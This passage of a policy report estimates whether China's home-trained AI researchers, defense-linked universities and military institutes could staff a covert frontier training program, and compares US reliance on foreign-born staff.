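For a monitor, the data's omission of engineers who have never published matters more than its errors over nationality. A foreign intelligence agency could repeat Ma and Yang's tracing every year and notice which authors had disappeared. Scaled up to the whole conference, their figures imply about 10,500 authors working in China, and a program of 200 would need about 2 percent of them. But unpublished engineers would not be on the list, and conference data cannot show how many of them China has.

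## How much of China's frontier expertise is home-trained?

Author lists in Chinese model reports show, at least roughly, who has worked on a large training run, which conference papers don't. Outsiders have studied DeepSeek's list most closely. Much of the case that China can build frontier AI with people who never left the country rests on two studies of that list, which the Hoover Institution and Stanford University released in April 2025 and June 2026.

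### How the DeepSeek studies worked

For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people credited on the five main papers DeepSeek had released by February 2025. They used OpenAlex, a research catalog whose software sorts papers into one profile per author. Each profile lists the author's papers, their citations, and the institutions printed under the author's name, going back to 1989. Zegart and Johnston put those institutions in date order to trace each person's career path, such as China, then the United States, then China again.

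The affiliations listed on papers therefore serve as a proxy for where researchers studied or worked. A foreign master's degree or internship that produced no paper would not show up.

The original study found institutions for 201 of the 223 researchers. The Hoover Institution update added two newer papers and used a stricter inclusion rule. In both studies, the "Key Team" is the 31 people who appear on every paper.

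| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known institution | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55% of those traced) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation, past or present | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors with no known institution | 22 (10% of all authors) | 85 (24%) |
| Key Team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 | 10 |

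As of 2025, all but four of the 201 had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point. Of the 49 with experience in the United States, 31 spent a single year there and nine spent five years or more. By 2026, 13 people had spent at least five years there, and most of them had returned to China. The length of a person's stay did not predict whether they went back.

### What the totals hide

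*US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) fairly reports the finding that China now produces frontier researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad. But the "over half" figure covers only the people whom Zegart and Johnston could trace. The 2026 share of the whole list would be 65 percent if all 85 untraced authors were home-trained, and 41 percent if none were.

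The number of people with no known institution also grew quickly, rising by 63 between the two studies while the full list grew by 133. The ten authors in 2025 who had a profile but no institution averaged about four publications and nine citations, so most people without a known institution are probably early in their careers.

The list also includes people who are not researchers. DeepSeek credits 148 contributors to its V3 model in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. The last two groups, about a quarter of the names, would not count toward a covert program's technical staff unless the annotators did skilled work.

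The Key Team figures matter most because those 31 people are the best candidates for the experienced core that a frontier program needs. In the 2025 study, fewer than half of them counted as home-trained, 14 had a foreign affiliation (an American one in eight cases), and three could not be traced. Only ten counted as home-trained in 2026. If the same three were still untraced then, 18 of the 31 now have foreign ties on record.

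That change is odd. Anyone who appears on all seven papers must also appear on the first five, so the two Key Teams should be the same 31 people. The earlier careers of the four people no longer counted as home-trained cannot have changed in 14 months. One or two might have listed a new affiliation abroad, but more likely the catalog moved papers from one profile to another.

### People with the same name

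Zegart and Johnston name Zhenda Xie, a Key Team member, among the most influential DeepSeek authors with long American experience, citing eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American optics society. But College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, which drew on the DeepSeek authors' own websites and professional profiles, reports that Xie studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and earned a doctorate at Tsinghua. A physicist with the same name works at Nanjing University, where he and his colleagues sent entangled photons between drones, according to Physics Today's *Quantum entangled drones share secure messages* (2021). His biography in *Optical Quantum Network using Drones* (Xie, 2025) credits him with more than 100 journal papers. The years at UCLA and Optica almost certainly belong to the physicist's career.

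Xie is not the only doubtful case in the 2025 study. It lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although Liang took both degrees at Zhejiang University and made a career in China. It lists Ruoyu Zhang as starting out in the United States, but College Towns found two degrees from Peking University. It lists Bingxuan Wang among those who went to the United States and stayed, but Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that Wang left DeepSeek for Tencent. Its American institutions include Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer center and a children's hospital, which it counts as one author's current employer. In all, the study links 211 mostly young people to 499 institutions, which is hard to believe of a team that attended the same few universities.

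These errors are a known weakness of the catalog. Many different Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a "Xiaohong Chen" whose profile holds 19,030 publications. *OpenAlex* (2025), a general review of the catalog, found profiles listing dozens of institutions, many of which the person had never belonged to. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked the records of 900 Chinese scholars and found that 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none. They also judged that the catalog often combined papers by different people in one profile.

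At least one test found few errors in author profiles. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 authors from machine learning conferences, in which 96 had profiles containing only their own papers. But those authors had published between 2003 and 2012, when Chinese names were much rarer at such conferences, and the research team had already used email addresses and other records to separate people with similar names.

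Merging two people into one profile adds foreign addresses to someone who may never have left China, which makes DeepSeek look less home-trained than it is. Splitting one person's papers between two profiles can have the opposite effect by hiding a stay abroad. So can a stay abroad that produced no paper. For DeepSeek, the merging errors seem to matter more. Zegart and Johnston name 12 of the 14 Key Team members with foreign affiliations. College Towns found degrees for seven of those 12, all from universities in mainland China or Hong Kong. Some of the seven may still have spent a year abroad as visiting students. If none did, 21 of the 31 would be home-trained.

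College Towns found degrees for 22 leading authors on several DeepSeek papers, not counting Liang. Two had foreign doctorates, one from Monash University in Australia and one from the University of Texas at Austin. Of the others, one had visited Stanford and another had a doctorate from Hong Kong. The sample is small and leaves out people with no public profile, but it rests on what the researchers wrote about themselves. It also agrees with Liang's statement to an interviewer that everyone on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model was local and none had returned from overseas.

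The home-trained share of DeepSeek's technical staff is therefore probably above the 54 percent in the 2026 update, and could be as high as 90 percent.

People trained in China can still learn from foreign companies. Several of these researchers spent time at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing. Daya Guo, a core author of the R1 model, did a doctorate run jointly by the laboratory and Sun Yat-sen University, and Xie was an intern at the laboratory. Microsoft also employs some of the scientists who supervised DeepSeek's staff as students. The company thus helped train these people in China, and it presumably has records of them. Most of their university professors, by contrast, took their own degrees in China, so home training at Peking and Tsinghua now goes back at least a generation.

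### Citations and skill

Most headlines also omitted that DeepSeek's authors with American ties are its most cited. The 80 people in the 2026 update with a US affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, and the nine in 2025 who had stayed longest in the US averaged 4,541. If citations measured the ability to build models, DeepSeek's strongest people would be its returnees.

The catalog's name mix-ups weaken this evidence. A profile that merges a DeepSeek engineer with an American hospital researcher has an extra country and extra citations, so these errors would make people with foreign ties look more accomplished even if they were not. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) confirms that such merging inflates citation counts. Medians are less sensitive to a few inflated profiles, and in 2025 the median was 565 citations for authors with US ties and 249 for all authors, so some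 of the gap may be real. But older researchers have had more time to travel and collect citations, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

Citations are a poor guide to skill for another reason. DeepSeek's papers have long author lists, and other scientists cite the papers constantly. A compliance officer named on the R1 paper would have gained as many citations from it as the person who designed the training method. The median citation count for the whole author pool rose from 249 to 681 between the two studies, which Johnston and Zegart attribute partly to the popularity of DeepSeek's own 2025 work.

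A high citation count shows that someone has published work others use, and that foreign observers can easily find the person. It doesn't show whether they could keep thousands of chips working or rescue a failing training run. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* compared the Key Team's average of 1,554 citations with a median of 338 for OpenAI's o1 authors. When averages are compared with averages and medians with medians, the OpenAI team comes out ahead, with an average of 4,403 against 1,059 for all DeepSeek authors, and a median of 338 against 249. That doesn't prove OpenAI's engineers are better either.

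The training runs are stronger evidence. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months on 2,000 chips. It said the run had no unrecoverable failures and the team never had to return to an earlier saved version. Experience is scarcest in pretraining, and a largely home-trained team did it well.

It is less clear how much of a model's quality reflects its makers' skill. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. One method of extraction is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A team can get good scores this way without working out how to achieve them itself. Distillation explains strong results in the late stages of training better than it explains a smooth pretraining run at V3's scale. Still,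 benchmark scores probably overstate what a Chinese team could do on its own after an agreement cut off access to better foreign models.

### The other laboratories

For China's other leading developers, the evidence is mostly about founders and heads of research. The table lists one leader per laboratory, based on public biographies.

| Laboratory | Leader | Studied at | Experience abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
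| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Zhejiang | None known |
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng, chief executive | Tsinghua | None known |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder | Chinese Academy of Sciences | None known |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Lin Junyang, technical lead in its early years | Peking | None known |
| Xiaomi's MiMo | Luo Fuli, head of the team | Beijing Normal, Peking | None known |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder | Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon | US doctorate |
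| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, founder | University at Buffalo | US doctorate |
| ByteDance's Seed | Wu Yonghui, hired in 2025 | Nanjing, University of California, Riverside | US doctorate, then Google |
| Tencent's Hunyuan | Yao Shunyu, hired in 2025 | Tsinghua, Princeton | US doctorate, then OpenAI |

Five of the nine leaders are home-trained as far as their biographies show, but a different choice of names would change the count. Lin's superior at Alibaba, Zhou Jingren, has a doctorate from Columbia University and worked for Microsoft, while Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory and StepFun's senior scientists include people with only Chinese degrees. Leaders are also a poor guide to the training of the staff below them, since companies may choose a famous returnee to attract investors and recruits.

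Most of these companies recruit from the same few universities. DeepSeek's authors in 2025 included 21 people from Peking University, 16 from Tsinghua, and ten each from Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing. Another state research body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has 153 affiliated institutions, had links to 53 authors, 18 of them direct. DeepSeek holds recruiting events at Peking and Zhejiang universities. Liang has described the team as new graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and a few people who left university a few years ago, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*. Some authors also came from universities with close ties to the armed forces, such as Beihang in Beijing.

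Know-how also moves between Chinese companies. Luo Fuli worked on DeepSeek's V2 before leading Xiaomi's model team. Guo Daya left DeepSeek for ByteDance, for a package reportedly worth close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, and LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* credits Yao Shunyu with recruiting Wang Bingxuan for Tencent. Tech Buzz China counts only 25 departures among the 391 people credited on DeepSeek's 27 technical papers, but a few people may be enough to carry a method to a new team. Luo, Guo and Wang all trained in China.

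### What returnees add

Returnees are few, but they hold senior jobs. Of the ten researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced from America back to China, two had founded companies, two had taken leading roles at large technology firms, and five were professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Tsinghua as an undergraduate in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and set up Moonshot in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest open models in the world.

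ByteDance and Tencent went further in 2025 by hiring from the leading American companies. ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, who had spent about 17 years at Google, in charge of basic research on its models. Yao Shunyu came from OpenAI and became Tencent's chief scientist. Both companies already had large AI teams and could afford to hire almost anyone in China, so their decision to hire from Google and OpenAI suggests they thought home-trained candidates lacked something.

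They may have wanted experience with large training runs. American companies have had more chips and have trained larger models, so their staff have seen faults that appear only in very large runs, and they know which unpublished ideas failed. A hidden cluster might attempt a run of 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Chinese teams have trained bigger models since R1, but a home-trained engineer can learn only from runs that Chinese companies have the computing power for.

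However, the companies with home-trained leaders do not seem to lag behind those with returnees. DeepSeek was already among China's leading AI companies, and arguably ahead of ByteDance and Tencent, before either of them hired its returnee. ByteDance's offer to Guo also shows that it will pay a great deal for skills acquired entirely in China. A returnee's knowledge of another company's methods also goes out of date. What someone who left OpenAI in 2025 knows about how it trained models is less useful by late 2026, although judgment about how to run a large research program lasts longer.

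Researchers who left China pass some of their expertise back without returning. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* describes prominent scientists in fields other than AI who returned after years of joint appointments and hands-on work with Chinese institutions. The same channel probably exists in AI, where American and Chinese researchers often write papers together. An agreement that restricted frontier research would narrow it, as would further Chinese limits on researchers' foreign travel.

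Returnees therefore look replaceable in a program that follows known methods. They save time, mostly by helping a team avoid mistakes that others have already made. They would be harder to replace in a program that had to go beyond published research at a scale no Chinese company had tried.

### Enough for which program?

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how many experienced people China has, which can be compared with the low, middle and high staffing estimates. The author lists for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 average about 180 names. Eight laboratories of that size (Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu) would have a total of about 1,450 people. If three-quarters of them are technical, as at DeepSeek, that leaves about 1,090. If 54 percent of the technical people are home-trained, that leaves about 580.

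| Program | Experienced people needed | Share of the 580 home-trained | Share of all 1,090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 25 | 4% | 2% |
| Middle | 50 | 9% | 5% |
| High | 150 | 26% | 14% |

The 1,090 includes returnees and people whose foreign ties are brief or exist only in the catalog. Both totals are crude. DeepSeek may have an unusually high share of home-trained staff, and Moonshot and StepFun may have a lower one. On the other hand, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent employ many more people than their published author lists suggest, and the corrected share for DeepSeek is probably well above 54 percent. Not everyone on a list has worked on a large training run. If only half of the technical staff had, every percentage in the table would double.

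The remaining jobs are easier to fill. Under the high figure, the program needs another 850 technical staff, who could be capable engineers without frontier experience. Based on the rates in the 2025 conference data, roughly 8,000 NeurIPS authors work in China, took their first degree there and have no foreign graduate degree. This count excludes engineers who don't publish.

China could therefore staff the low and middle programs with home-trained people alone, though returnees would help. A single company comes close to staffing the middle program. At the 2026 share, about 80 of the 148 researchers and engineers on DeepSeek-V3 would be home-trained, and a program would need 50.

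China nominally has enough home-trained people for the high program, but the program would need about a quarter of them, or half if only half have real experience, and would have to take them from companies that compete hard to keep them. Adding returnees to the pool lowers the share to 14 percent, but their knowledge would matter more than their numbers. The high program assumes years of invention with no foreign papers to copy and no stronger foreign models to learn from, and no Chinese laboratory has yet worked under those conditions.

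## Do China's defense-linked universities and military institutes hold a hidden reserve?

Foreign observers know a good deal about DeepSeek's staff because the company publishes their names. A covert program would gain more from equally skilled people whose names are not public. The most likely employers of such people are the universities and institutes that serve China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They train and employ very large numbers of able engineers, but there is almost no public evidence that any of these institutions has trained a large general-purpose model.

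### Universities, academies and arms makers

The best-known group of defense-linked universities is the Seven Sons of National Defense: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, and two universities in Nanjing, one specializing in aeronautics and the other in weapons science. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the arms industry, runs all seven. Murphy's Harvard paper *The Seven Sons of National Defense* places them somewhere between military academies and ordinary civilian universities.

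About half of these universities' research spending goes to defense, according to *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske 2019), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). According to one Chinese estimate, more than half of their academics have worked on defense projects. Harbin Institute of Technology spent about A$400 million on defense research in 2018, nearly as much as the Australian government's entire defense science budget.

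The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha is part of the PLA. Its engineers built the Tianhe supercomputers, one of which was the world's fastest in 2010. The Academy of Military Sciences leads and coordinates research for all of the armed forces, according to ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, which grew out of Joske's study. State-owned arms companies also have their own laboratories. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), the largest electronics company among them, has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes.

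The defense-linked group is hard to define. By 2019 China's defense industry agency had signed agreements to help develop 61 universities that other bodies supervise. They included Peking, Tsinghua, Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing, the four largest university sources of DeepSeek's 2025 authors. ASPI now rates Peking University "high" risk and lists it as cleared for secret work. If every university with such an agreement counted as defense-linked, the group would include most of the people foreigners already know about. The question of a hidden reserve therefore mainly concerns the Seven Sons, the PLA's own institutions and the arms companies.

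### How many graduates enter defense work

More than 10,000 Seven Sons graduates a year join the defense research sector, according to Joske's figures for 2017 and 2018. That is just under 30 percent of those who find jobs, which implies about 35,000 employed graduates a year. Among doctoral graduates the share is as high as half, and Beihang reported 51 percent for 2016.

A later count by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is much lower. Its report *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* found that state-owned arms companies directly hired 6,000 graduates of 29 leading universities in 2019, about 4,500 of them from the Seven Sons. Most of the gap is probably because CSET counted only direct hires by the arms companies, while the universities' reports, which Joske used, also count jobs in the nuclear weapons program, at some suppliers and at the Seven Sons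 themselves.

Both totals cover every subject, including aircraft structures and explosives, so only a minority of these graduates can have studied machine learning. If one in 20 of Joske's 10,000 had done so, the defense sector would gain about 500 such people a year. The middle estimate for a covert program includes 150 technical staff without frontier experience, and the high estimate 850. At 500 a year, the Seven Sons would produce enough candidates for all 850 positions in under two years. The one-in-20 proportion is a guess, but this conclusion does not depend much on it.

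The state can also direct some graduates into particular jobs. A national scholarship pays for 2,000 students a year to study subjects chosen by the arms companies or the nuclear weapons program. In return, the students must work for their sponsor for five years after graduating.

### Why foreign observers might miss them

Secrecy rules affect these people more than they affect the staff of a commercial laboratory. Chinese law requires anyone who handles state secrets to get approval before traveling abroad. By late 2017 more than 150 universities held credentials for classified weapons work, which require them to meet standards for protecting the research and managing the people who do it. All of the Seven Sons are cleared for top-secret projects. Results from those projects can't appear in open journals, so scientists who spend their careers on classified research may leave less of a public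 record than those who publish conference papers.

Laboratory names can also obscure defense ties. Joske found more than 160 defense laboratories on civilian campuses and noted that many omit "defense" from their English names. One type usually appears in English as a Ministry of Education laboratory, sometimes with the label "B-category", so a foreigner reading an author's affiliation could easily mistake it for an ordinary academic post.

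The arms companies' laboratories are even more obscure. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), another CSET study, found that many of them have limited public profiles. One exception is the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, a CETC subsidiary whose website advertises software for military decision-making.

Obscurity is useful to a covert program only if the people have the right skills, or can learn them quickly.

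### The models they have trained

Beijing Institute of Technology has published one of the clearest examples of a defense-linked university building a language model. *MindLLM* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes two models that an eight-person team trained from scratch, with 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team did most of what a frontier company does, at a small scale. They cleaned about 1.8 terabytes of Chinese text collected from websites, tested how different mixtures of data affected learning, and trained models of up to 500 million parameters to predict how well a larger model would perform.

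By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token (a short piece of text). The larger MindLLM was trained on 500 billion tokens, which took about 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 400 times as much. Both versions of MindLLM scored about 25 percent on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge in English, roughly what guessing would get, though several larger open models of the time did no better.

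A bigger model came from Soochow University, one of the 61 universities with a defense-agency agreement. Li, Tang and colleagues reported training a model with 15 billion parameters in *OpenBA*, a paper listed on Harbin Institute of Technology's research portal. The table compares these two models with two from Chinese companies that have no special role in the arms industry.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters |
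| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MindLLM-3B | Beijing Institute of Technology | 2023 | 3.1 billion |
| OpenBA | Soochow University | 2023 | 15 billion |
| Unnamed model | China Telecom, a state-backed phone company | 2024 | 1 trillion |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan, a food delivery company | 2026 | 1.6 trillion |

Parameter counts are a crude measure, because a model can have many parameters and little training, and the companies' models are newer. Hardware is more informative. Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. China Telecom used tens of thousands for its two models, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. Engineers on those projects had to deal with faults that appear only in very large clusters, and an eight-person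 university team training a small model would have encountered few of them.

Larger models may exist at NUDT or elsewhere. Chinese-language papers could describe some of them, and a secret one would have no paper. Still, McFaul and Bresnick, who had analyzed thousands of PLA purchasing documents, concluded in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models.

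China Telecom's AI institute would give the Chinese state at least one large team to call on without going to a private company. The institute is not a hidden military reserve, though, because China Telecom is a state-backed company with no special role in weapons work.

### What the military asks for

The PLA publishes many of its requests for equipment and software, which give a rough idea of what its own researchers can't or would rather not supply. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed documents that included requests to set up models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek-based system that could translate, extract information and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles.

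The PLA seems to favor DeepSeek. Reuters found it in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen in only one (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools within six months.

The PLA has asked for models from other companies too. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes records cited in the November report by two House of Representatives committees. In October 2024 the PLA asked for Zhipu's GLM models to use on an office network, and in January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that would use both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request in May required model families from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on a network with no internet connection.

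When military researchers make their own models, they often start from someone else's. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChatBIT, a Chinese military model adapted from Meta's open Llama family. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers, many of them at military institutions, distilled stronger models into small ones. A team at NUDT shrank an image model to run on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences shrank a target-recognition model for exercises at sea.

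One of the papers came from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted help with sensitive source code but judged outside models unsafe for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. They apparently had no strong military model to use instead, though a secret program might have had one and not shared it with them.

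The PLA's purchases from companies are weaker evidence than they seem that it can't build its own models. Armies buy general-purpose software when companies make it better and more cheaply. Scale AI, an American startup, built a defense version of Llama for American military users, although the United States has the engineers to build its own model. The PLA also favors quick prototypes, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), and adapting a free model is much faster than training one. A military clinic that wants help with medical records would use DeepSeek even if the PLA had a secret model.

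Requests for command systems and cyberattack training are stronger evidence, because a military would want to use its best model for them. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province sought a training ground for cyber operations that would use DeepSeek "and other large models" for attack and penetration. Overall, the evidence suggests that the PLA depends on civilian laboratories for its best models. The records cover only its public procurement, so they can't rule out a classified effort.

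### Little money and few chips

Public contracts also give some idea of the scale of work at defense institutions. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CETC won 90, and the Seven Sons together won 114, led by Northwestern Polytechnical with 33. The contracts the study describes are mostly for applied AI work on drones, simulators, signal processing and decision aids, and none resembles training a general-purpose model.

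The contracts were small. Those awarded to universities and research institutes averaged about $161,000, enough to buy five H100 chips at 2025 prices. Those awarded to state-owned companies averaged about $747,000, enough for 24. The study covers a small fraction of PLA purchasing and excludes everything classified, so it could have missed a large project.

Chip purchases were small too. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to study electromagnetic and infrared signals with existing DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the Washington research group C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry,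 but none of the buyers it gives as examples is one of the Seven Sons.

Such lists omit Chinese-made chips and any smuggled chips that no public document mentions. A defense institute could have a large cluster of Huawei processors that appears in none of these sources. But the documented purchases are on the scale of ordinary university research, and staff can't learn to keep 10,000 chips working by running a cluster of 16.

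### Ability and experience

NUDT is the most likely of these institutions to have some of the scarce skills. Its supercomputer engineers split one calculation among thousands of processors, replace failed parts and save their work so that a crash doesn't ruin it, which is close to the cluster-software job in a frontier program. *Training large-scale language models with limited GPU memory* (Tang, Qiao and Yin, 2025), a survey from NUDT's parallel-computing laboratory, covers methods for training models too large for the available memory. The laboratory evidently understands the problem, but the survey reviews other people's methods, and the journal received it in October 2023, so it is not evidence that the laboratory has trained a large model.

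Pretraining is harder to learn at a distance than the later stages of training, because it depends on judgment that people gain by working on large runs. Supercomputing work teaches little of that judgment. Adapting DeepSeek's models for a command system also teaches little of it, because the civilian company has already done the pretraining. Military researchers who distill and fine-tune models are practicing the later stages, which people can already learn on small clusters.

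Defense-linked institutions could gain the missing experience from graduates who have worked at civilian companies. The civilian and defense sectors already recruit from the same universities, and about 70 percent of employed Seven Sons graduates work outside defense. Huawei was the largest employer of Harbin Institute of Technology's 2018 graduates, while AVIC, the state aircraft maker, ranked third. Some DeepSeek authors came from Beihang. These graduates could bring what they have learned back to a former professor's laboratory, but those named on a company's technical report are already visible researchers.

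Joint laboratories are another way university researchers could gain experience training large models. The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* reports that leading Chinese technology companies now sponsor research centers on campuses, and that universities have set up offices to pass their discoveries to industry. These arrangements mainly move research to companies rather than training experience to universities, and a professor with a company grant doesn't necessarily get to watch the company's largest training run.

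The House committees also report that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees judged with "moderate confidence" that the unit and Zhipu had a line of contact, but they did not describe the conversations. The visitors might have been customers asking about a product, which would fit the purchasing records.

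There is no public evidence that defense staff have worked inside a company's pretraining team. If the state arranged it, an able engineer would probably learn more from a year alongside such a team than from reading papers. But the engineers would then be known to the company's staff, the people a monitor would interview first.

For now, defense-linked institutions could probably fill most of the 150 jobs in the middle program that need no frontier experience. They might also supply some of the 50 experienced people, most likely for cluster software. The state would still have to get most of the pretraining specialists from civilian companies or China Telecom. A covert program based at a military institute would therefore take fewer people from laboratories that foreign observers watch closely, but it would still take some.

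### Institutions on foreign lists

Foreign governments already pay close attention to these institutions. In 2019 Joske rated 92 of them "very high risk" for foreign partners, including 52 PLA institutions, 20 civilian universities and 12 arms companies. ASPI's tracker now covers more than 180, and its *CDUT Monthly Newsletter April 2026* (2026) announced that ASPI had matched them all against sanctions and export-control lists from nine regimes. CETC's 54th Research Institute and its Nanjing institute are on the Entity List, the US list of organizations that need a license to receive controlled technology. Joske also linked at least 15 civilian universities to espionage, export-control violations or work for the nuclear weapons program, which gives counterintelligence services reason to watch them too.

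Many of the staff have also left records abroad. Between 2007 and 2017 the PLA sent more than 2,500 scientists to train and work at foreign universities, and some of them hid their military employment. AVIC sent more than 700 engineers and managers to British, Dutch and French universities over about ten years. Even the nuclear weapons academy published more than 1,500 papers with foreign co-authors after 2000, and an official there claimed in 2015 that it sent hundreds of young researchers abroad each year. *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that American universities still admit thousands of Chinese nationals with academic ties to the military and the arms industry each year.

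Secrecy about publishing is also uneven. One military intelligence unit wrote a paper about its own source code, so it was not taking much care to hide its researchers. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation found the 80 papers and patents in open sources, and each paper names its authors.

Most of these lists, however, cover institutions, not individuals. A foreign agency can watch Beihang's publications and purchases, but it can't follow each of the 10,000 or so Seven Sons graduates who enter defense work every year, most of whom have done nothing to attract notice. Even a well-known scientist's disappearance can be hard to interpret. In April 2026, ASPI reported signs of a quiet purge in the upper ranks of Chinese science, and a foreign observer might not be able to tell a dismissed professor from one who had moved to a secret project.

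## Could the United States do it with citizens alone?

The United States has more people with frontier experience than any other country, but it relies on foreigners far more than China does. In the 2025 conference data, only about a third of researchers working in the United States had earned their first degree there. A covert program limited to citizens would exclude many of the people who build today's strongest models, though the number depends on how many foreign-born staff have become citizens.

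### How many are foreign-born

The companies don't publish their employees' nationalities, so the evidence is indirect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a senior researcher at a leading American laboratory who put the foreign-born share of researchers at "well over 50%" and said that many employees were Chinese nationals. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories at up to 70 percent.

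The second figure may not be independent evidence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET finding that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in America in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That category includes Americans who studied abroad.

The immigrant share looks higher among the best-known people. All 11 researchers Meta first named to its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants educated in other countries, according to Metz and Tan. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reported a count in which 25 of 42 top American AI startups had at least one immigrant founder. Neither count is much evidence about the engineers who keep a cluster running.

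### How many of them are citizens

Many foreign-born staff are American citizens. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was born in South Africa and became an American in 2002.

The best data on citizenship cover people with doctorates in computing and come from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering. In 2023, about 36,350 people with these doctorates had jobs in the United States (*U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*).

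| Status | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native-born citizens | 13,200 | 36% |
| Naturalized citizens | 11,500 | 32% |
| Permanent residents | 8,350 | 23% |
| Temporary residents | 3,350 | 9% |

About 64 percent of them were foreign-born, close to the estimates for the AI companies, but half of the foreign-born had naturalized, so 68 percent were citizens.

The citizen share is probably lower at frontier companies, whose staff are likely to be younger than computing doctorate holders in general and so have had less time to naturalize. Permanent residents usually wait five years before applying for citizenship, and people from India and China can wait many years for permanent residence. Temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of American computing doctorates in 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, while citizens and permanent residents together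 earned 1,103.

Most of these graduates stay. Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering Talent* reports that 32,650 of the 44,450 visa holders who graduated between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023. In an older survey cited in CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. But a student who graduated in 2024 may not become a citizen until the mid-2030s.

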